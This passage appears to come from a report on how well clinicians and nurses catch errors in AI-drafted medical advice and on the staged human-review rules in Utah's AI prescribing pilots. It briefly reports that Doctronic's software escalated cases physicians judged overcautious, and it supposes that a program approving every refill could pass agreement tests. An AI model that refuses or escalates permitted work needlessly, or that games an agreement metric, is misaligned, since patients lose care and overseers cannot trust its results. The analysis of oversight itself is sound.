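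The trial had no group that worked without the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped them a great deal, while incorrect advice reduced their accuracy to below its starting level.

This pattern predates chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers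 and by less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among the most experienced.

The suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong far more often than those of a real screening product, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead experts, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary practice. A clinic should worry most about the run of ten correct suggestions, because a chatbot that is right 98% of the time will produce many much longer runs.

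Reviewers may also assume that nothing is wrong when the AI flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually high number of AI errors. Still, a draft reply that doesn't mention an emergency could have a similar effect on a nurse who would have recognised the emergency from the patient's message alone.

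Notes written by software raise the same difficulty. In *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is much better than the result for message drafts. One reason may be that reviewers can compare a dictated note with what somebody said. Review may not work as well for AI-written notes, where O'Kane and colleagues found that most errors were omissions, which are harder to notice.

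The most favourable older result from routine care concerns electrocardiograms, which trace the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, reports that clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and that one patient in ten received unnecessary drugs as a result. Clinicians, who could inspect the trace themselves, therefore rejected about three-quarters of the wrong readings.

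The table applies these rough rates to the 20 serious errors in the clinic's weekly drafts. The tasks differ too much to rank the reviewers.

| What people reviewed | Share of errors caught | Errors left out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to patients (Biro) | About 33% | 13 |
| Mammogram ratings, least experienced readers (Dratsch) | About 20% | 16 |
| Mammogram ratings, most experienced readers (Dratsch) | About 46% | 11 |
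| Automatic readings of heart traces | About 75% | 5 |
| Speech-recognition notes | About 88% | 2 or 3 |

None of these rates reaches the 95% the clinic needs. Until it measures how many serious errors its own nurses catch in drafts, the clinic would be wise to assume they catch a third, the rate from the most similar task.

### Evidence of less deference

Some trials in real care give a better impression of clinicians working with AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how PreA, the chatbot in the trial of 2,069 patients discussed earlier, gave the specialist a report with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. To check whether doctors were copying the report, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the notes of doctors who had received it from those of doctors who had not. The classifier did little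 better than chance. The researchers also found no significant differences in the recorded histories, examinations, diagnoses, tests or treatments.

Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. It is good evidence that the doctors did not paste the reports into their notes, but the researchers had deliberately made that difficult by showing each report on the patient's phone. Doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, and the trial did not measure whether they caught PreA's errors. Consultations became shorter, and 63 of the 72 doctors who found PreA useful named its diagnostic suggestions as valuable, so the doctors were not ignoring the reports altogether.

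The arrangement is still worth copying where it fits. If a nurse has to write the final sentence about a dose instead of accepting the chatbot's, a wrong dose in the draft can't reach the patient unless the nurse types it. The nurse could still type the wrong number, and the clinic would lose some of the time it hoped to save.

Breast screening provides stronger evidence that people can work well with AI. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% under standard double reading, with no increase in false alarms. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something the clinician can check easily, such as a marked area on an image. Checking a fluent diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this explanation as a hypothesis. It fits both the Swedish trial and Dratsch's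 experiment reasonably well, because Dratsch's radiologists received a rating for the whole mammogram.

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 35 studies of AI-drafted replies in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. In one pilot described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no change.

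Heavy editing is mildly reassuring because it shows that clinicians read the drafts, but it doesn't show that they found the errors. A nurse can delete an opening line and still miss a wrong dose. Low use of drafts may also protect patients, if clinicians discard the worst ones and write their own replies. Setting staff a target for using drafts would remove that protection.

### Four conditions for a reviewer

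In a commentary presented by Duke Health, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen write that for human judgement to protect patients, reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. They apply these conditions from the purchase of a system to its retirement. A clinic has to translate each condition into something it can check.

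Training for reviewers should cover the specific chatbot they check, as well as hallucinations in general. A nurse reviewing draft replies about medicines needs to know which records the chatbot can see, whether the medication list includes drugs from other clinics, and what kinds of errors the chatbot made in the silent run. If it tends to leave out when a patient should seek urgent help, the nurse can check for that first. The clinic should also tell nurses when an update has changed the drafts.

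Review time depends on the output. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. Visit notes are longer than portal messages, but the example shows that careful review can take up the time a chatbot saves. The clinic's nurses take about 17.5 hours to write 350 replies about medicines from scratch, at three minutes each. They need under 12 hours to review drafts at two minutes each, but about 26 hours at 4.5 minutes each. The chatbot saves the clinic time only if review averages less than three minutes per draft.

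Studies of real portals have produced conflicting results on whether drafts save time. A New York University study found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, though reviewing and editing might offset it, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care doctors, and compared AI-written replies with a set of real ones. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing an AI-written reply than they would writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

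Drafts may still make the work feel easier. In a Stanford pilot covered by the systematic review of early evidence, clinicians saved no measurable time, but their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell. This helps tired staff, but it may also carry a risk. In Biro's study, 80% of the physicians said the drafts reduced their mental workload, and the same group missed most of the errors. The survey can't show whether the lighter workload caused the misses.

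Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient, justifying the lack of a biopsy, and risking blame if the tool turns out to be right. The doctor has the authority to disagree, but agreeing takes much less effort. The message clinic should make rejecting a draft at least as quick as approving it, and should not ask for a written reason each time.

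A reviewer must also be able to act on a suspected error. A nurse who thinks a draft is wrong may need to open the record, phone the patient, ask a pharmacist or stop all drafts on that subject until someone investigates. AMIE's reviewers could not contact patients directly, which may partly explain their poor editing.

The four conditions seem sensible, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. The physicians in the 2025 diagnostic trial arguably had most of what the commentary asks for: 20 hours of training, more than 12 minutes per case, freedom to ignore the chatbot, and full control over their answers. Flawed advice still lowered their scores substantially, though it may have mattered that they knew about language models in general and not the particular faults in front of them. A hospital should therefore require the four conditions before review starts and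 also ask for a measured detection rate.

### Whether the review is only symbolic

Some critics think the problem goes beyond poor working conditions. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note in The BMJ that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. This approach assumes that clinicians who already lack time and attention can care for patients while reliably correcting complex systems they can't inspect. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that it makes clinicians the final guarantors of safety and shifts responsibility away from developers.

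*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports a similar view from the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II. He argues that current oversight relies too much on individual clinicians to use each recommendation safely, and he urges policymakers to reduce that reliance.

Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a conventional program that predicts sepsis, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that an external study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors who saw the alerts one patient at a time could not have measured either rate.

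*Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a Viewpoint in The Lancet by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, argues that human review is more symbolic reassurance than real protection, according to the summary Pakenham-Walsh (2026) posted to a global health forum. They say clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning AI outputs properly. They add that AI can spread existing inequities on an unprecedented scale, and that a single reviewer will miss some of the resulting harms, particularly to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

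Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one input among several in their deliberations, that communities have authority to suspend harmful systems, and that the organisations that design and deploy these tools carry more of the liability. They also observe that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very many patients, it is unrealistic to assume a human is always available for oversight, and doing so could increase risk.

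The experiments support much of this criticism, but calling all review "symbolic" goes too far. Even if the clinic's nurses caught only a third of the errors, they would stop nearly seven seriously wrong replies a week, or almost 350 a year. The clinic would be mistaken only if it treated a nurse's approval as proof that a reply was safe, or blamed her for missing an error that most reviewers miss.

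Others reply that institutions can fix review by designing it better. According to Duke Health's summary of the van de Sande commentary, hospitals must build oversight into the clinical, organisational and technical environment rather than rely on individual vigilance. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) offers a more detailed plan, in which the amount of checking increases with the severity of possible harm, the difficulty of reversing it, the uncertainty of the output and the risk of unfairness to some groups. Low-risk work would get a brief check, high-risk work would require the doctor to reason independently before signing, and the most serious or disputed cases would go to a second reviewer. Institutions would be responsible for local testing and monitoring, and developers for the model's design and known limitations.

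The critics and the designers agree that a hospital can't rely solely on a doctor at the end of a shift to catch a chatbot's errors. They differ mainly on how much protection a redesigned check could provide. Pan and colleagues based their plan on the literature, without collecting data, and acknowledge that it could slow work and cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop noticing warnings because they see so many. The plan's value depends on whether its individual remedies help staff catch more errors.

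### Remedies for poor review

Warnings on individual outputs have direct experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Both reviewed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the cases contained planted errors, as in the 2025 trial. One group saw only the advice. The other was also shown the chatbot's benchmark accuracy beforehand, then a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

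This result is encouraging, though the benefit could be quite small. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than the errors a good model makes naturally. Models trained on similar text could all make the same error, and a wrong draft would then get a green light. A clinic that wants to use traffic lights would need to test how often its own drafts with serious errors get a green light, and whether nurses read green drafts less carefully.

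The case for having AI explain its advice is weaker than it first seems. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The advice gave a single diagnosis, five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis. The group given step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

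Their figures on wrong advice only partly support that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a single diagnosis adopted it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the short text around it was right. The reasoning therefore doesn't seem to have made radiologists any better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning probably arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, but it disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

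The list of five diagnoses is the format to be wary of. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw this list still adopted that choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of assessments. This is surprising, because a list of alternatives ought to remind doctors to consider them. The comparison rests on only four to seven wrong diagnoses among the 20 cases in each format, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But it is enough to show that a hospital shouldn't choose a format just because it looks like good clinical practice. Sánchez also warns that explanations written after a decision may not reflect how the model reached it, and can raise doctors' trust without improving their judgement.

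Having reviewers record their view before they see the chatbot's output is attractive because the output can't anchor that initial view. Sánchez recommends this order as part of "calibrated reliance" but treats the idea as a framework whose effects nobody has estimated. In an early experiment, reported in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, answered questions about triage and treatment, then reconsidered their answers after reading GPT-4's advice. All the physicians answered first, so the experiment can't show whether that order is safer than seeing the advice at once.

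In the clinic, a nurse could read the patient's message with the draft hidden, mark how urgent it is, and note the one thing the reply must include. This would take about 20 seconds per message, or about two hours a week for the 350 messages about medicines. It should help most with omissions, because the nurse would have a note to compare with the draft. Before adopting this step permanently, the clinic should compare the share of errors nurses catch with and without it, since nurses in a hurry might tick "routine" every time to reveal the draft.

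Showing sources makes a claim easier to check. For example, if a draft lists a patient's dose of a drug as 5 mg, a link could open the line of the record where that dose appears. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify, so easier verification would probably reduce deference. Sánchez cites a review of safeguards that favours answers tied to identified sources over written justifications alone. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the difficulty of checking, not whether links help nurses catch more errors. Links also can't reveal omissions, such as an allergy that the chatbot left out. A short list of what each type of reply must contain is likely to be more useful for catching those.

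Reviewers need enough time to check each message, so their workload needs a cap. Pan and colleagues propose limiting the burden of verification by concentrating it on risky outputs. The clinic can set a provisional cap of 30 medicine drafts an hour, which gives the nurse two minutes for each, and then measure error detection at 20 and 40 drafts an hour. If detection is no better at 20, a lower cap would only make patients wait longer. Messages above the cap should wait or go to another nurse, because approving them automatically would send them out unchecked.

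A clinic can plant errors by inserting drafts with known mistakes into the review queue. Biro's simulation and the diagnostic trials show that this method can measure how well reviewers catch errors. They don't show that it makes reviewers more alert, though it might, because an occasional planted error would interrupt the long runs of correct drafts that build trust.

The clinic can start with a practice session before launch, using old messages so that no patient is at risk. If nurses catch all 60 of 60 planted errors, the clinic can be about 95% confident that their detection rate is at least 95%. If they miss one, the clinic needs to have planted more than 90 errors to be equally confident. Alternatively, a second person can look for errors in drafts that nurses have already approved. To show that no more than one in 1,000 approved drafts contains a serious error, that person would have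 to read about 3,000 of them without finding one. That takes 50 hours at a minute per draft, and the second reader will also miss some errors.

A practice session with a realistic 2% error rate would need 3,000 drafts to include 60 errors. Most clinics will use fewer drafts and a higher error rate, and should expect nurses to score better than they would in routine use. The planted errors should resemble those from the silent run and include omissions. Once the chatbot is in use, the clinic could plant five errors a week, if the software stops those drafts from being sent and patients still get correct replies on time. Managers should tell nurses about the tests in advance and not use the results to discipline individuals, or nurses will spend their effort on spotting the test drafts. The tests should continue, because skills can fade. Sánchez reports that doctors at four Polish centres found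 precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before it entered routine use, and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. Other changes over the six months could explain some of that fall.

If two nurses each independently caught a third of the errors, about nine of the 20 would still get past both. The clinic would need eight such nurses per draft to catch 95% of errors. Two nurses who each caught 78% would be enough if their misses were independent, but nurses with similar training may overlook the same errors. A program that checks drafts before the nurse sees them may help more than a second nurse. If the program removed 17 of the 20 errors and nurses caught two of the remaining three, the clinic would meet its limit. However, the three errors the program missed might also be the hardest for nurses to catch, so the clinic has to measure the detection rate with the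 program running.

If nurses catch only a third of errors in the practice session, and no remedy raises that rate enough, the clinic has to reduce the number of errors that reach them. In the earlier example of selective answering, the strict threshold left serious errors in 0.1% of drafts. Nurses who caught a third of those would lower that to about 0.07%, which is within the limit, but they would have to write 70% of the replies themselves.

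## Reducing, restoring and monitoring review

A clinic that has measured how often its nurses catch errors in the chatbot's drafts knows how much review it needs at launch. But reading every draft takes a lot of staff time, and after six months without a serious error, managers will ask why nurses still do it. The clinic should decide before launch what evidence would allow nurses to read fewer drafts and what event would make them read every draft again.

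Utah has published the most complete example of such rules. Since October 2025 the state has signed agreements with several companies whose software renews or issues prescriptions. Physicians at first approve every prescription, and they check less only after the company shows good results.

### A temporary promise not to enforce the law

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), which can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that relaxes a state rule for one company, one product and a defined set of tasks. According to OAIP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also sign, which for prescriptions usually means the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term can last up to 12 months.

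The first health agreement was between Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) and Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. The parties signed it in October 2025, though it is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The agreement allows Doctronic's software to authorise a pharmacist to renew a prescription that a clinician has already written. The Division promises not to pursue the company for unlicensed practice over these renewals, or to discipline a clinician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue, and OAIP can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

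A hospital could copy the expiry date and the power to cancel. If approval for lighter review lapses after a year, the people who want to keep it have to produce evidence for it, whereas an indefinite approval continues until somebody else finds evidence for ending it.

### Three sets of stages

Doctronic's software checks a patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label, and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. Legion Health, an online psychiatry clinic, renews medicines such as antidepressants for stable patients. Nolla Health's app goes beyond renewals by grading acne from photographs of the face and writing first-time prescriptions for creams and gels.

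| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 250 refills in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians approving each prescription |
| Review after release | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients |
| Sampled review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |

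A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, at which the software must halt and hand the case to a person. Legion's percentages come from a Utah Department of Commerce summary. Nolla's conditions for advancing come from *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary of the agreements by the law firm Holland & Knight. The numbers of Nolla patients come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). HealthDay mentions only one physician in the first stage, but Holland & Knight and OAIP both specify two.

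Accounts of Doctronic's first stage also differ. Under the signed agreement, physicians had to approve renewals for the first 250 patients, regardless of medication. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gave the number as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. OAIP's FAQ resolves the discrepancy by listing an amendment that replaced the rule in the signed agreement. The pilot previously advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately, with OAIP's approval.

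The amendment makes the test much stricter. The agreement sorts about 190 medicines into at least nine classes. If those are the groups OAIP means, physicians will approve at least 2,250 refills before all the medicines have left the first stage. More importantly, the software's good results with hay-fever tablets no longer count towards moving blood thinners to the next stage.

Groups can still be too broad. The original cardiovascular class contained both atorvastatin, a common cholesterol tablet, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms that can also cause dangerous ones. Since far more people take statins, 250 cardiovascular refills might have included no flecainide. OAIP has since removed flecainide from the list, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. The example clinic would face the same problem if it counted all its medicine replies together, so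 it should require a minimum number of replies for each of the riskiest drugs.

### Exclusions and escalation

None of the pilots covers controlled substances. The refill pilots also exclude new prescriptions and dose changes, and Legion's excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines. Nolla's app is not allowed to prescribe tablets, and must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

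As a general rule, OAIP is less willing to test a use the greater and less reversible the harm from a wrong answer. This rule is close to the harm rating recommended earlier, and it limits the damage from missed errors. For example, a reviewer who misses one in ten errors poses less danger when the worst likely outcome is peeling skin.

Patients in every prescribing pilot can ask for a human, and pharmacists can send a doubtful refill back to a physician at the company. The automatic triggers vary in precision. Doctronic's software must escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a condition an auditor can check. It must also escalate when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement does not give the thresholds.

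Legion's software escalates signs of suicidal thinking, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours". At eight business hours a day, that is three working days, and the review may then wait in the queue before a clinician reads it. The Department of Commerce describes the escalation as immediate, so "24 business hours" may mean one working day or apply only to less serious cases. Clinics should set such deadlines in ordinary hours, counting nights and weekends, and measure the time until a person responds.

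OAIP requires companies to treat escalation as a sign that the software is working, and writes agreements so that companies gain nothing by escalating less. This is a good principle but hard to enforce, because a company must use a physician's time on every escalated case.

### Returning to full review

OAIP has published an explicit rule for restoring review in two October pilots, Nolla and Expect Fitness. Each company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The report pauses the software's independent decisions, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. In the sampling stage, physicians must also immediately review any case with a reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

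Doctronic's agreement has no such automatic step. The company must report complaints and any harm it learns of, but the agreement gives no deadline in hours. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, OAIP can ask for more information and a plan, and an inadequate plan voids the agreement. OAIP could order full review sooner, since it can change or cancel the pilot, but a person would first have to notice the problem and decide to act.

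Even an automatic rule depends on the company hearing about the harm. A patient who bleeds after a bad renewal will probably go to the nearest emergency department, where nobody may know that software renewed the prescription. To improve their chances of finding out, companies could message every patient a few weeks after a renewal to ask about new symptoms and hospital visits, and treat a lack of reply as missing information.

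### Where the pilots stand

At last report, Doctronic was in its first stage. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP)'s *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* described two monthly reports and no serious safety incidents. In July 2026, physicians were still checking every decision, though the company hoped to drop those checks soon, according to The Insider, a Russian news site summarising an Associated Press report. The 12-month term ended in October 2026. According to OAIP's FAQ, the office has yet to decide on any continuation.

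The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's accounts of Legion, including *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, describe the stages but give no results. Nolla began serving patients on 5 October 2026, so it has been operating for only two months. The state announced two more pilots the same day, in which August AI will renew medicines for long-term conditions and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises. Both companies need written approval before they reduce human review.

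None of these companies has publicly reported moving to review after release. The later stages are therefore still plans, and Utah cannot yet show whether lighter review is safe.

### What 250 cases can show

Legion's first test allows the software and the physician to disagree at most four times in 250, because a fifth disagreement would lower agreement to exactly 98%, and the test requires more than that. Four disagreements is an observed rate of 1.6%, but a program with a true rate of about 3.6% would still have four or fewer one time in 20. The upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, is therefore about 3.6%. The table gives the corresponding limit for each test if the company only just passes.

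| Test | Most disagreements allowed | True rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Legion, first 250 | 4 | 3.6% |
| Legion, next 1,000 | 9 | 1.6% |
| Nolla, first 100 | 5 | 10% |
| Nolla, next 400 | 20 | 7% |

Legion would need about 460 cases with only four disagreements to show with the same confidence that the true disagreement rate was below 2%. With 250 cases, a program that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time has about a one in eight chance of passing. If the company could try three times with fresh cases, its chance of passing at least once would be about one in three. OAIP says that a company that misses a benchmark can't advance. A rule like that should also limit the number of attempts or require more cases after each failure.

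Nolla's first test is the weakest. Five disagreements in 100 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 10% of prescriptions. The low risk of acne creams makes that rate easier to accept. OAIP's FAQ refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot can advance, which would be a better test than the 100 patients HealthDay reported.

Rare errors are even harder to find. If reviewers see no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate *p* could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none ((1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05). If 250 cases contain no errors, the rate could therefore be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 in 1,000. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a 78% chance of not appearing in 250 (0.999²⁵⁰), and a 29% chance of not appearing even in the 1,250 cases in Legion's first two stages.

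The strength of Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops depends on how many patients should have triggered one. If ten of the first 100 patients are pregnant or have another excluded condition, and the app catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. OAIP could get a much better estimate by having testers pose as 300 excluded patients, since catching all of them would put the miss rate below about 1%.

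Sampling has the least power to find individual errors. When physicians check 10% of prescriptions, about 22 errors have to occur before they have a 90% chance of seeing at least one. With a 5% sample, the lower end of Doctronic's range, about 45 errors have to occur. If the software issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one serious error per 1,000, a 10% sample would take nearly two years to reach that 90% chance. Reports from patients and pharmacists would probably expose the problem sooner, so a company in the sampling stage should put at least as much effort into collecting those reports as into the sample.

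The example clinic can apply the same arithmetic to its 350 weekly replies about medicines. To release them without review, it would have to show that the drafts contain no more than one serious error per 1,000. That requires about 3,000 consecutive drafts without a serious error, which would take nearly nine weeks. At the present error rate of 2%, the clinic should expect seven serious errors in the first week, so the drafts would quickly fail the test and nurses would rightly continue to review them.

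### Agreement is not accuracy

All these calculations are about how often physicians agree with the software. They would measure its errors only if physicians noticed every error and never objected to a correct decision. If reviewers catch a third of errors, as in the simulation with draft replies, four disagreements in 250 could mean 12 actual errors, or 4.8%. If nurses caught errors at the same rate and found none in 3,000 drafts, the true error rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

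A high agreement rate can also be easy to reach. Legion accepts stable patients on established medicines, most of whom should presumably get their refill. If 1% should not, a program that approved every request would agree with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time. It would pass Legion's first test nine times out of ten while approving every refill it should have refused. A separate target for the cases that physicians would refuse would keep such a program from passing.

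A single rate would leave out much of what the first results from Doctronic show. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

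Out of 1,000 requests, the software would therefore have renewed about 65 that the physician would not yet have renewed. An agreement rate of 91% would fail Legion's test and Nolla's, but Doctronic's agreement sets no minimum rate. According to OAIP's earlier report, Doctronic used a published risk scale to assess its first disagreements and rated none of them worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Asking for a blood test before renewing a tablet may be good practice or excessive caution, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which.

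Physicians judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If the software did not ask about black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, the physician would not know about them, and both would approve a blood thinner that the patient should stop taking. To find such errors, a second clinician would have to telephone some patients and take the history again.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, defends the results by noting that physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair comparison, and if physicians agree with each other only about 91% of the time, a threshold of 98% partly measures how readily they defer to the software. But two physicians can disagree because one is careful about kidney function and the other about drug interactions, and a program can match their rate of disagreement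 while handling both badly. The clinic should have a small panel settle each disagreement, and record which side was right and how much harm the mistake could have done.

Agreement on one task also does not carry over to another. Before the pilot, Doctronic reported, in a study by its own researchers, that its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Agreement was eight percentage points lower on renewals, the actual task.

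The Utah tests also give reviewers an incentive to agree with the software. The companies employ the physicians who review it, and they need high agreement to advance. A Legion physician who has already disagreed four times knows that a fifth disagreement could keep the company from advancing. There is no evidence that anyone has approved a refill for this reason, but a regulator should not have to rely on reviewers to resist the incentive. Nolla's pilot partly addresses this by having a physician chosen by the licensing board oversee the reviews.

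### The dispute over suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent a letter, signed by 11 of its 14 members, asking the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, pending further discussion. The signatories had learned of the agreement only after the software was live. They argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

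The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the two offices wrote that the pilot already met the standard of care because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had examined the proposal, that OAIP could cancel the pilot, and that the Board's role was advisory. They also invited the Board to look at the data and help assess future proposals.

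This reply addresses the immediate danger reasonably well if the physicians were reviewing carefully. It does less to answer the Board's main objection, about what happens when they stop. A suspension in April would have removed little risk to patients, but it would also have had few drawbacks, and the Board could have commented on the later stages before the state was committed to them.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) gave a fuller answer two weeks later in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It pointed out that ordinary renewals often fall short of the Board's description. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. OAIP conceded that these comparisons are imperfect, because a pharmacist can speak to the patient and a full medical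 record matters most in long-term illness.

One option in the memorandum was to require Doctronic to obtain each patient's record or else arrange a free video appointment. OAIP recommended a milder rule, under which the company must offer both but may continue if the patient declines. One reason was access, since an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider. Another was that the list of medicines already excluded those for which a full record mattered most. The second reason is weak, because the same memorandum proposed requiring current laboratory results on file for patients on two blood thinners and an anti-clotting drug. It also proposed that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Physicians were also asking for laboratory results in some of the cases where they disagreed with the software.

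Those drug-by-drug rules are nevertheless the best part of the memorandum. Before each refill of a blood thinner, for example, the software would ask about bruising, blood in the urine, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The patient would also see a physician at about 90 days and then twice a year. A clinic could adopt these rules almost unchanged for its replies about the same medicines.

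On 13 May the consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) supported the Board's demand, warning that pressure to work quickly could turn a physician's supervision into "rubber-stamp approval". It asked for records of when physicians intervene, override or reject the software's output, and for a record of every interaction showing what information the software used and how the clinician responded. The experiments on automation bias support the warning, but not the assumption that continuous human review would be safe, since the physicians in them were reviewing every case.

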